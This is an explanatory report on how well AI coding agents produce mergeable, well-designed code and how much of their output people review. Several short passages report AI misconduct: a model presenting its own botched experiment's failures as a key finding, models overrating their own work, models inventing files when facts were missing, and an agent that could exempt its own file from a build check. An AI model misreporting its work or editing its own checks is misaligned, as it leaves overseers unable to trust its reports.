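Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested models on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October round, which had 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research and building interactive data tools. Each model had its own workspace, about the same background information a new employee would get, and one attempt without help.

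Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with 65% of the points on Epoch's marking scheme. But *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) says that Epoch would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

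*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including newer ones, in its November round. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but no model met the standard for employees on any task.

These results are only indirect evidence about code, because most of the work isn't programming and in October the models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding than on tasks that needed broader judgement. But they show how much a score depends on the marking. If Epoch had given zero to any work that fell short of its standard, as FrontierCode does when a patch fails a blocker, all six models would have scored zero in November. Partial marks better measure how much of the work a model can do, but a team deciding whether to stop checking needs something closer to FrontierCode's rule.

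### Whose taste, and who applies it?

Cognition has an interest in the results because it sells Devin and, according to its research page, trains its own coding models. The published scores don't look biased in its favour. SWE-2, apparently the latest of its SWE models, came third of the eight models on version 1.1 and sixth on version 2.0.

A bigger problem is that outsiders can't check the grading. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, and Epoch AI reviewed version 1.1 and concluded "not enough info". Cognition's main accuracy claim is also unclear. Lu and colleagues write in one place that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false-positive rate than a rival benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and in another that it makes 81% fewer classification errors than "other leading benchmarks". METR's study is reassuring because METR doesn't sell a coding agent and also found a large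 gap between passing tests and being mergeable.

The differences in maintainers' taste are harder to dismiss. METR's four maintainers turned down almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. They judged those patches about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so they seem to have disagreed mostly about finishing touches. But FrontierCode can count a finishing touch as a blocker. Another maintainer of jsonschema might have accepted the stray `std::cerr` lines. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that writing the criteria is subjective. Their post gives no scores for human programmers, so it's hard to know whether 49.1% is far below what a competent newcomer to these projects would get.

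Models also do some of the judging. In Epoch's November test, models ranked their own output above better work by people, which is a good reason to distrust a model's overall rating of a patch. FrontierCode limits its judge to comparing the diff with one written criterion. A model can probably check reliably whether every line of a warning goes through `LOG_WARNING()`, but its verdict on whether code is "readable" deserves less trust.

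### Are agents learning design judgement?

Scores may be rising because agents are getting better at design, or because they are learning what graders look for. Latent Space's *AINews FrontierCode Benchmarking* describes benchmarks of this kind as turning into feedback loops for training models. A model rewarded for meeting maintainers' criteria could learn to account for the next change to the code, or it could pick up habits that maintainers happen to like. Scores on familiar kinds of task could not show which of these it had learned.

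Unfamiliar tasks make a better test, and version 2.0 comes close to that because its tasks are larger and come from more projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored only 9 and 11 percentage points lower on it than on version 1.1, while the other six models scored 19 to 27 points lower. The two leading models' skill therefore seems to carry over fairly well, which would be surprising if they had learned only to satisfy the earlier graders. This evidence is only suggestive, since a harder test can separate strong models from weaker ones however they were trained.

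But a stock habit does no harm where it fits. An agent that always sends a whole warning through one function avoids the jsonschema fault, even if it couldn't explain why.

### After the merge

Outside benchmarks, maintainers have already merged a great deal of agent-written code. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents and 4,027 from people, all opened in public projects between December 2024 and July 2025. For merged changes, Kraishan looked at what happened in the next 90 days, including whether anyone reverted (undid) the change:

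| Author | Share merged | Reverted within 90 days | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 63 |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 96 |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 495 |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 61 |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 76 |
| People | 76% | 11.5% | 52 |

Only Codex's and Devin's revert rates differed from the human rate by more than chance would explain, and they differed in opposite directions, so an average for all AI-written code would hide this. The merge rates are harder to interpret because people gave the agents different tasks and may have reviewed some changes before opening a pull request.

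Kraishan also counted later changes to the file that each pull request had altered most. Claude Code's pull requests had the fewest later changes for their length, with a median of 0.5 per 100 changed lines, compared with 5.3 for people. But its pull requests were almost ten times as long, and without the adjustment for length, the difference was negligible.

These results give no sign that accepted agent code caused unusual trouble in its first three months. They don't show that agents write code as well as people do, because maintainers had already rejected the changes they disliked, and users may have given agents the simpler and better-specified tasks. The measurements are also rough, because Kraishan identified reverts from the messages attached to later changes in the same file. This method misses rewrites that weren't described as reverts and may count reverts of someone else's work.

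Poor design can easily survive for 90 days. Maintainers have little reason to revert a fifty-first `print` that works, and the stray `std::cerr` lines would do no harm until someone changed where warnings go. The decline that Orlanski and colleagues measured in *SlopCodeBench* built up as agents repeatedly extended the same program, and a real project may take much longer than three months to go through that many extensions.

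METR adds that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more code. For example, the jsonschema blocker would matter less if agents reliably found the stray lines before changing `LOG_WARNING()`.

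## What counts as good design when an agent writes most of the code?

If maintainers' standards change as agents write more code, a benchmark built on today's standards can't settle what good design should mean. Programmers have given three main answers. Some say design matters less now, because code that agents can quickly rewrite doesn't need to be easy to change. Others say it matters at least as much as before, because agents also work with limited context and copy the patterns they find. A third group would keep most of the old aims but write them as rules a machine can enforce.

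### What the old rules were for

In 1972, David Parnas compared two ways of dividing up a small program that produced an alphabetical index. The obvious way gave each processing step its own module. Every module then depended on how the program stored its text, so changing the storage meant changing them all. Parnas preferred to list the decisions most likely to change and hide each one inside a module, so that a change to the storage affected only one module.

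John Ousterhout's book *A Philosophy of Software Design* (2018) develops the same idea. Ousterhout recommends "deep" modules, which do a lot of work behind a small interface, and describes three symptoms of bad design: a simple change requires edits in many places, a programmer has to keep too much in mind, and it isn't clear what the programmer needs to know.

Agents reduce some of these symptoms more than others. They can make fifty edits with little effort, and they can take in more text at once than a person can, though still a limited amount. But they have no obvious advantage over a person when they lack a fact they need and nothing in the code shows that it is missing.

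### The case for disposable code

The Phoenix Architecture's *Most of Your Architecture Was Just Expensive Code* (2026) makes the best argument that design matters less, though it only partly accepts that conclusion. Companies often kept a framework or database for a decade because replacing it meant rewriting millions of lines, and people came to think of such choices as architecture. If agents can do the rewriting, many of these choices stop being important.

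The essay proposes a test in which we imagine regenerating the whole system tomorrow and ask which differences anyone would mind. Few people would mind a different web framework, but people would mind if the payments service gained write access to the company's ledger, or if a request that used to be safe to repeat now took effect twice.

Some experiments suggest that agents can cope with messy code. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) used six pairs of codebases. The two versions in each pair had the same architecture and behaviour, but one had far more of the faults that an automatic code analyser reports, such as duplicated logic and tangled functions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, and its pass rate was the same on clean and messy code. Chapados and Sagenschneider's experiments likewise gave little evidence that spreading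 complexity out makes agents' code more correct.

However, because both versions in each pair had the same architecture, the study can't show whether boundaries between modules matter. Each task was also a single change, graded on tests of the new behaviour, so the study would have missed any problems that built up later.

There are also good reasons to keep code that already works. *Hyrum's law* holds that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, documented or not. *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* gives the order of items in a data file as one example. In the server-monitoring program, an operator may have a script that looks for the exact words "disk nearly full". A regenerated program that prints "disk almost full" would pass any test that didn't check the exact wording, but the script would miss the warning. The old code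 has also been through review, testing and real use that the replacement hasn't.

*You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* argues that a team that uses agents to write twice as much code takes on twice the maintenance, unless the agents also reduce the time needed to maintain the code. Suppose, for illustration, that each month spent writing code leads to 10 days of maintenance in the first year and 5 days in every later year. Five years of maintenance would then take 30 days, longer than the writing took.

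Disposable code therefore works to the extent that the tests and specification cover what people care about. Covering all of it is realistic for a throwaway script or a small component with a precise specification, but not for most large systems. The Phoenix Architecture concedes that regenerating only the code gives "a different program that happens to pass the same tests".

### Agents have limits too

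People who think design still matters point out that in a well-divided program, an agent has to read less before making a change. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent lacks the facts that a change depends on. They invented four software libraries and had models update code from version 1 of each library to version 2, with 12 requirements per update. Without the rules or the files in the prompt, the models met none of the requirements in any of 154 attempts. With both, they met at least nine of the 12 in 299 of 300 attempts.

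Models used a fact equally well whether it was next to the relevant code or at the far end of a 128,000-character prompt. Human memory doesn't work this way, so advice to keep related things close together on the page may matter less for agents. But when a fact was missing, models often guessed a value or made up a file. Some models always reported that they couldn't proceed, and others never did.

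A design that reduces the number of facts an agent must know to make each change should also reduce how often the agent has to guess. This is Parnas's argument applied to agents, and it seems stronger than the argument for tidy functions. But it has a limit, because on SWE-bench problems, which the models had probably seen in training, the files an agent read didn't predict whether it succeeded.

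Agents also copy what is already in the code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI product for which Codex wrote all the code. Codex reproduced existing patterns, including poor ones, and the team used to spend every Friday cleaning up. One bad example can therefore spread much faster than it would among people, which may partly explain the erosion that Orlanski and colleagues measured.

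Borg goes further in *CodeHealth as a Prerequisite and Compass for Coding Agents* and argues that high-quality code has never been more important, because agents can change it with fewer unintended side effects. Borg does research for CodeScene, which sells a tool that scores code quality. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that Ramirez and Ekler compared a different quality score with agents' success at fixing issues, and that the link was stronger for some models than for others.

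Cleaner code may at least save money. Trivedi and Schmitt's agent used 7 to 8% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) on the clean versions, and it returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which makes the analyser that defined "clean" in the study. Sagenschneider found lower costs in the more concentrated code, so any saving probably depends on the kind of tidiness.

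### Which aims survive?

*Hiding detail behind a small interface* was partly a way to cope with the limits of human memory, but the main reason for it is that details such as storage formats and tax rules will change no matter who writes the code. An agent may be able to update every caller in its own codebase, but it can't update a customer's program that uses the same interface, so hiding detail is still worthwhile. Wrappers that hide almost nothing are harder to justify, since they give both people and agents one more thing to look up.

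*Avoiding duplication* loses more of its justification. Agents take over the work of typing repeated edits, but Balepur and colleagues found that they can miss copies. It still makes sense to keep a single copy of any decision that has to stay consistent, such as the format of a warning, but code that merely looks alike can stay separate. Lopopolo's team follows roughly this policy. It prefers shared utilities inside the product, but sometimes has Codex rewrite part of a public library when that is easier than working around the library's behaviour.

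*Readable names* help models as well as people, because models learned from code that people wrote. Mohammadi and colleagues had seven models update code that used Pydantic, a popular Python library, without seeing the code. When the researchers replaced all the library's names with unfamiliar ones, all seven models got stuck at the same point, with 66 of 70 attempts passing the same 24 of 79 tests. Conventional names may matter even more now, because they let a model use what it learned from similar code. But an agent may also rely on a name that has become misleading.

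*Local reasoning* means judging a change by reading only a small part of the program. It used to depend on the limits of human memory, and now also depends on the limits of the context window. It also guards against Ousterhout's last symptom, a fact that nobody knows to look for. For instance, an agent that silences `warn` during repairs has to know that the function prints only once per problem. If the module instead kept a list of reasons to hold messages, the agent could add "under repair" to the list without knowing this. Local reasoning seems the aim most likely to become more important, because people who review an agent's diffs need it too.

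### Rules that a machine enforces

Lopopolo's team tried to preserve these qualities without writing any code by hand. In five months, Codex produced about a million lines in roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team divided each business area into fixed layers and allowed dependencies between them in only one direction, so code that handles data can't depend on the user interface. Linters, which check source code without running it, reject any change that breaks this rule, and their error messages include instructions the agent can use to fix the violation.

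The team first put all its guidance in one large instruction file, but the file crowded out the task, went out of date and was hard to check. The team replaced it with a map of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents. When a document doesn't get Codex to follow a rule, the team turns the rule into code. Lopopolo says companies usually put off such strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers. Within the boundaries, Codex can write code in a style people wouldn't choose.

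*Agentic Code Quality* (2026) argues that agents produce too much code for anyone to read, so more of the quality has to come from automatic checks, including architecture rules. The Phoenix Architecture gives a hypothetical example in which an agent fixes a refund bug by writing directly to the ledger. The tests pass, but a rule against that dependency fails the build, so the agent has to use the accounting interface instead.

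OpenAI's account is limited evidence because the company sells Codex and its team had no comparison group. Lopopolo also acknowledges that nobody knows how coherent such a codebase will stay over several years.

### Does spelling out the design help?

Two experiments tested how agents respond to explicit design requirements. In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) had agents build the same web service from scratch in 80 ways. The service handled articles, comments and user accounts, and a fixed set of 291 checks tested its behaviour. Every task named one of eight web frameworks. Harder versions added up to three more requirements: a four-layer architecture, a particular database, and a particular library for accessing it.

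Among combinations of model and harness that passed more than half the checks at the start, adding all three requirements lowered the pass rate by an average of 30 percentage points. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites the figure as 27, perhaps from a later version of the original paper.

The detailed results suggest that agents can follow design rules. The agents rarely broke the structural rules, and when Dente and colleagues stopped penalising violations, the average drop shrank only from 30 points to 28. Most of the failed programs had the required structure but did the wrong thing. The layered architecture by itself caused a drop of 9 points, whereas requiring a database caused a drop of 14 or 19, depending on which one. A database is also more work to get right, whatever the design.

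The extra requirements reduced the weaker models' scores to almost zero. Qwen3-235B fell from 29.6% to 2.3% in one harness and from 26.2% to 0.8% in the other. GPT-5.2, one of the strongest models tested, also fell substantially, from 78% to 48%.

Agents' results also varied by framework, averaging about 50% with Flask and Express, where most behavior is explicit in the code, and about 25% with Django and FastAPI, which rely more on conventions. This fits the advice to make rules explicit, although agents did worst with Hono, another minimal framework.

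Canedo (2026), in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, kept the requirements the same and changed how the specification expressed them. Six models built a small task-management service in which components had to communicate through a shared message channel, called an event bus, and never call each other directly. Each model received the same architecture in five formats, three times each, for 90 runs. The formats included ordinary prose, diagrams, and OpenAPI, a standard way to describe a web service. Another, "TypeScript contracts", consisted of interfaces written in code plus a list of architecture rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the results from 1 to 10 without knowing which format the agent had received:

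| Model | Prose | OpenAPI | TypeScript contracts | Gap between best and worst of five formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.42 | 8.42 | 8.42 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 7.33 | 6.58 | 7.50 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.08 | 6.83 | 6.83 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.58 | 7.25 | 7.08 | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.75 | 6.50 | 6.67 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.83 | 6.92 | 4.50 | 2.42 |

Canedo concludes that structured specifications help weaker models most. The two Claude models fit this well, since Haiku trailed Sonnet by 2.8 points with prose but only 1.2 with OpenAPI. The OpenAI models don't, because format mattered about as much for GPT-5 as for GPT-5-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the largest gap, mainly because it scored badly with the TypeScript contracts. Chance could explain many of these differences, since each format had only three runs and Sonnet's scores with one diagram format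 ranged from 7.25 to 9.50.

In Canedo's most striking result, Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented an average of 33% of the service's web addresses when given prose and 100% when given TypeScript contracts. But the model's averages for the five formats were all 33%, 67% or 100%, as they would be if each of the three runs had implemented either all the addresses or none. If so, the improvement from prose to contracts came from two runs.

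Clearer structure probably helps weaker models more, but the evidence is limited. The two experiments don't conflict, because asking a model to meet more requirements is different from stating the same requirements more precisely. Neither experiment included the strongest models of late 2026.

### One rule in three forms

A team can express a design constraint with different degrees of force. Take the rule that only the warning module may print a warning. The weakest form is a sentence in the agent's instruction file:

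```text
Send every warning to operators through warn() in alerts.py.
Never print one directly: the log sorter needs the time that warn() adds.
```

An agent may overlook this, especially late in a session, or follow the wording and miss the purpose, as Claude Opus 4.8 did in the `LOG_WARNING()` task. The reason in the second line should help with cases that the rule's author didn't foresee, but Ghimire and Damian cite a survey of popular projects in which 74% of such instructions gave no reason. Research is mixed on whether these files help at all. In the studies Ghimire and Damian review, agents followed explicit instructions well and benefited most from prohibitions, but general overviews of the codebase didn't help.

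A rule in an instruction file may also be false. Ghimire and Damian checked 184 dependency rules from the instruction files of open-source projects and found that existing code already broke 33 of them (18%) when they were written. Nearly all 33 stayed broken. By contrast, the instruction files were wrong about where files and folders were only about 2% of the time. A false rule can do damage, because when a written standard contradicted the code, Mohammadi and colleagues' agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when it led to worse code.

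The second form is an interface:

```python
from typing import Protocol

class Alerts(Protocol):
    def warn(self, text: str) -> None: ...

def check_disk(server: str, alerts: Alerts) -> None:
    ...
```

Every function that checks a server now receives an object for sending warnings, so the agent doesn't have to search for the right one. A type checker will report a call to `warn` with an argument of the wrong type. But the agent can still use `print` inside `check_disk`, and it can't tell from the interface that `warn` prints only once per problem.

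The third form is a check that fails the build:

```python
import ast, pathlib, sys

for file in pathlib.Path("monitor").rglob("*.py"):
    if file.name == "alerts.py":
        continue
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(file.read_text())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.Call) and getattr(node.func, "id", "") == "print":
            sys.exit(f"{file}:{node.lineno}: use warn(), which adds the time")
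```

This script reads every other file in the program and stops with an error if it finds a call to `print`. The agent can't merge another `print` by mistake, and the error message gives the alternative. But the check also blocks harmless uses of `print`, and it misses warnings written with `sys.stderr.write`, which an agent could use without meaning to evade the check. An agent with permission to edit the script could also exempt its own file.

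Canedo's results show that an automatic checker can miss design violations. In 11 of the 90 runs, the checker found no violations, but the judging model scored the agent 5 or lower for following the constraints. Some components obeyed the rule against importing each other but bypassed the event bus by receiving each other as arguments at start-up. In three other trials, Canedo gave the agent no architecture instructions. None of the resulting programs had an event bus, but the automatic score for following the architecture was still 96.8%.

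The three forms work best together. The check catches the common mistake, the interface makes the right choice easy to find, and the sentence gives the reason.

### Who chooses the design?

An agent produces a design even if nobody states one. *Architecture Without Architects* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) identifies five ways this happens. The choice of model and the way an agent splits up a task both affect the structure of the code. Default settings, project templates and the standard ways tools connect to other services settle further design choices. Some of the design therefore comes from whoever made the template or the tool, and usually nobody records the reasons for it.

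The wording of a request matters too. Konrad and colleagues had Claude Code build a customer-service chatbot from three prompts. The first was for a chatbot that answered questions from a list, and the result had 141 lines in two files. The second required answers in a fixed data format, which took 472 lines. The third gave the chatbot tools for searching, looking up accounts and passing a customer to a person, and the result had 827 lines and a database. Konrad and colleagues call this an illustration, not an experiment, and some of the extra code was unavoidable because the prompts were for different features. The example is still useful because whoever wrote the third prompt got a database without asking for one.

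The agent's own design choice isn't necessarily bad. In Canedo's trials without architecture instructions, Sonnet put all the data in one shared store, and every web address worked. Sonnet's average score fell from 8.42 to 5.08, largely because the judge compared the code with an architecture the agent had not been given. For a small service that keeps everything in memory, a shared store may well be the more sensible design.

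A person can instead choose the design and leave the coding to the agent. *Coding Is Dead, Long Live Programming* describes a developer doing this on Brighter, an established messaging framework. The developer asked for a tool to find configuration mistakes. The agent's first design was reasonable but overlooked that users configure Brighter at different levels. Its second described the framework's message pipelines without using the existing code that builds them. The agent proposed extending that code only after the developer explained how it could help. The developer could correct each plan before the agent wrote any code, but only because they already knew the codebase well.

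When a team enforces rules, it decides which boundaries matter, and the agent chooses everything inside them. At OpenAI, the engineers chose the rules, and Codex wrote even the linters that enforce them.

Someone also has to decide when to remove a rule. The Phoenix Architecture warns that an enforced rule can outlive its purpose and block good changes for years, and recommends recording who introduced it, why, and what would justify removing it. Suppose the operators replace their log sorter with one that adds the time itself. The main reason for banning `print` may then be gone, but the build will still fail on any code that uses it, and an agent that sees only the error message will keep working around the ban.

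## How much agent output do people review now?

Automatic checks enforce only the rules someone has written down, so catching other design faults depends largely on someone reading the change. Open-source projects publish their pull requests and review comments, so researchers can count how often people comment. Companies mostly keep theirs private, so evidence about their reviews comes from surveys and a few firms that have released figures.

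### Pull requests with no recorded review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests that agents wrote in popular open-source projects. Kraishan followed pull requests from the same 2024–25 set after they were merged.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share of all | Share of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% | |
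| By agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% | 58.8% |
| By people and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% | 31.1% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% | 10.1% |

People therefore took part in the recorded review of only 15.9% of these pull requests. The paper's text gives 40.34% as the share of reviews that involved both people and agents, but its table gives the correct figure, 31.1% (4,034 out of 12,975). The wrong figure has the same digits as the count, so it is probably a slip.

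The low rate seems to have little to do with agents writing the code. Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 of the agents' pull requests with human-written ones from the same projects. People took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones. Most of the unreviewed changes came from the remaining projects, where about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review.

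Among the reviewed pull requests in the shared projects, people reviewed 25.2% of the human-written ones without an agent reviewer, compared with 8.1% of the agent-written ones.

### What the record leaves out

Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, because they couldn't tell a silent approval from no review at all. Maintainers may have read some of these pull requests carefully, found nothing wrong and merged them without commenting.

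The person who gave the agent its task may also have checked the code before opening the pull request. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, notes that many agent-written pull requests come from the account of a developer who often works on the project. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites SWE-chat, a study of coding sessions in which users pushed back in 44% of turns and only 44% of the agents' code ended up in commits. Agents probably overwrote some of the missing code themselves, and users can object to what a program does without reading its code. But the figures show that people reject a lot of agents' work before anyone can review it publicly.

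Some developers have nobody else to review their code. *Agentic Code Review* (2026) points out that a solo developer with no users faces a different problem from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. A missing review matters much less for the solo developer.

Rates also vary a lot by agent. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found no review comments on 90.6% of agents' pull requests and 98.2% of Codex's. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh found that Codex wrote 64% of the agent pull requests they identified in popular Python projects. An average over all agents may therefore reflect Codex users more than anyone else. Those users may well read the diffs in Codex and open a pull request only when satisfied, which would fit the high merge rate that Kraishan found.

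The number of human comments can also overstate how closely people reviewed the code. Of the human comments on agents' pull requests, 28.4% were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, and 7.1% were commands to other automated tools. The remaining 64.5% included real criticism, but also comments like "LGTM" ("looks good to me") and "thanks".

### Newer figures from AI projects

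*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives review figures up to June 2026 for the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. It covers only merged pull requests, and counts one as reviewed if someone other than its author submitted a formal review, which on GitHub can be an approval with no comment.

By this measure, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. That gap disappeared when every contributor was given equal weight, so it seems to come from the people who submit the most.

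People reviewed a much smaller share of pull requests from 42 accounts that used automation to submit them in bulk. Each of these accounts merged at least 300 pull requests in at least one quarter. People reviewed about half of their pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% at the lowest point since then. Among projects that were active throughout, the share fell less, to about 40%.

These rates are far higher than Duma and colleagues' 15.9%, but the two studies don't contradict each other. Bodkin and colleagues counted silent approvals, left out rejected changes, and chose organisations that usually have several people available to review.

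Reviewers left fewer comments per line of code, however. By June 2026, the number of human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for the others. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign of declining attention. But the rate could also have fallen without reviewers writing fewer comments, because regular contributors were typically submitting 2.8 times as much code. The same number of comments spread over 2.8 times as many lines would lower the rate to about 36% of its earlier level. The comparison between the two groups is rough, because the researchers could detect AI use in only 17% of pull requests and the true share is surely higher.

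### What reviewers write about

*Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (Haider and Zimmermann, 2026) used a small open model to sort 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests into 12 themes. The largest theme, with 38.5% of the comments the model could classify, was whether the code worked and how it implemented features. Restructuring or simplifying code accounted for 14%, documentation for 11.4%, style for 10.3%, requests to undo something for 10% and security for 2.9%.

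This scheme has no separate theme for design. A comment like "use `warn` here" could fall under features, whose keywords include "pattern" and "helper", or under restructuring. A more serious problem is that Haider and Zimmermann don't describe removing comments written by bots. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) started with 9,403 comments on accepted agent pull requests and kept only 2,735 after removing bot comments, bare acknowledgements and non-English text. The 12 themes may therefore reflect comments by review bots as much as comments by people.

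*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compares people's review comments on human-written code with their comments on agents' code. It covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects up to November 2025, including 6,519 that a person started about an agent's code, and sorts the comments into Bacchelli and Bird's categories. About half of the human comments suggested improvements, whether a person or an agent had written the code. Questions about context, intent or design decisions made up 31% of the human comments on human-written code, but 17% of those on agents' code.

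On agents' code, 32.6% of reviewers' comments suggested a change without asking a question or naming a weakness, compared with 11.7% on human-written code. This makes sense if reviewers don't expect the agent to know why it did something. But reviewers uncover design decisions by asking questions like "why does this hold messages instead of dropping them?", and they seem to ask agents fewer of them.

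Zhong and colleagues also found that conversations about agents' code had 11.8% more rounds, a small difference of about 0.2 comments on top of an average of 1.76. Some of the extra rounds achieved little. In one 16-turn exchange, an agent offered to open a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create one when the reviewer asked where it was.

Farrag came closer to measuring attention to design by counting review comments that named existing code outside the change. Of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests, excluding those by bots and by the pull requests' own authors, 6.5% did so. In one, a reviewer of a documentation change recommended featuring a different function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched. A reviewer who spots a fifty-first `print` and points the agent to `warn` is doing the same thing. Such comments were more common in larger codebases, and human-written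 changes showed a similar pattern. The true share is probably higher, because Farrag's software recognises only exact names and would miss a comment like "we already have something for this". Even so, only a minority of review comments seem to draw on knowledge of the wider design.

### What companies report

LeadDev, which publishes for engineering managers, reported in April 2026 that 57% of organisations require manual review of all AI-generated code. The figure doesn't show how many teams follow that policy.

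In a second LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Kerner (2026), writing in VentureBeat, reports that the survey had 377 respondents in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom finished it. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI review tool, sponsored the survey.

Reviewing AI-written code doesn't always involve fully understanding it. When asked how well they understood such code, 58% of respondents said they grasped its intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said that reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's effect on the architecture, and 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer attention. A team can therefore review every change and still miss most of the design problems.

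Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those same agents wrote. This is compatible with the 82% figure, because a person and an agent can both review a change. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and benefits if readers conclude that human reviewers can't cope, so the findings about strain deserve some caution, though the 82% figure is less favourable to CodeRabbit.

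Some people at AI companies describe reading very little code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who places Anthropic at a stage where people step in only for exceptions. These individual remarks don't give a review rate for either company. But AI writes at least 75% of the new code at both, so other companies may end up working the same way.

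### Three times as much code to read

Meta has published the clearest figures on how much there is to review. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that over one year the number of significant lines in each change landed (merged) by a person rose by 105.9%. The number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%, and agents accounted for more than 80% of that increase. Multiplying the two gives the growth in code per developer:

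lines per developer = lines per change × changes per developer

2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1

On this estimate, each developer produced about 3.1 times as many lines as a year earlier. The estimate is exact only if the figure for lines per change is a mean and covers the same changes as the figure for changes per developer. It may not, because changes per developer counts only changes that people landed, while lines per change may include changes that software landed or that the author abandoned.

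Suppose a developer used to make 10 changes a month of 100 lines each, and now makes 15, of which 10 have 206 lines and five are automatic clean-ups of 20 lines. The monthly total has risen from 1,000 lines to 2,160, a factor of 2.2, although multiplying the growth in the number of changes by the growth in their median size would give about 3.1. Either figure is much larger than any plausible increase in how fast people can read code.

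At Meta, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is dropping, and Adams and colleagues saw thousands of changes waiting for review in some large groups. They give these figures to explain why Meta built a system that automatically approves low-risk changes. That gave them a reason to stress the problem, but the figures come from the company's own records.

Others have found smaller increases. Houck reports that the median pull request grew by 64% in an analysis by DX, a company that measures developers' productivity. In LeadDev's November survey, half of respondents said that each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests than before their organisation adopted AI tools, and 67% said pull requests had become larger. Review had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%, and 45% said review capacity was the main bottleneck in delivering software.

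Developers are unlikely to make up the difference by reading more. In research that Houck describes, they wanted to spend about 7% of their time on review. For a developer who spends that much, reading 3.1 times as much at the same speed would take about 22% of the working week.

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Murphy-Hill (2026) interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 at one large software company. Reviewers were moving toward high-level concerns such as design and intent, but the size and number of pull requests made this harder, as did submitters who took too little responsibility for their code.

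Using AI reviewers wasn't associated with less difficulty keeping up with reviews. The teams with the longest queues may have been the keenest to adopt the tools, so this doesn't show that they are useless. The measures developers rated most useful were giving reviewers time and support, making authors check more before they submit, and directing reviewers to what matters most.

### Less trust, and more evidence

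Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 practitioners the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. They recruited through open-source projects and LinkedIn, so the answers mix open-source and company experience.

| Respondents' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust at the start | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
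| Reasoning through the critical cases oneself is enough to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block a change if part of it can't be verified in time | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve such a change and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |

So most reviewers wanted to work through the critical cases of AI-written code themselves, but Meta's figures suggest they don't have the time. Of those who found such code harder to approve, 40.5% cited missing project context or constraints as a reason, and 27.2% cited needless complexity and duplication. One explained that duplication is hard to spot when a reviewer sees only the changed files.

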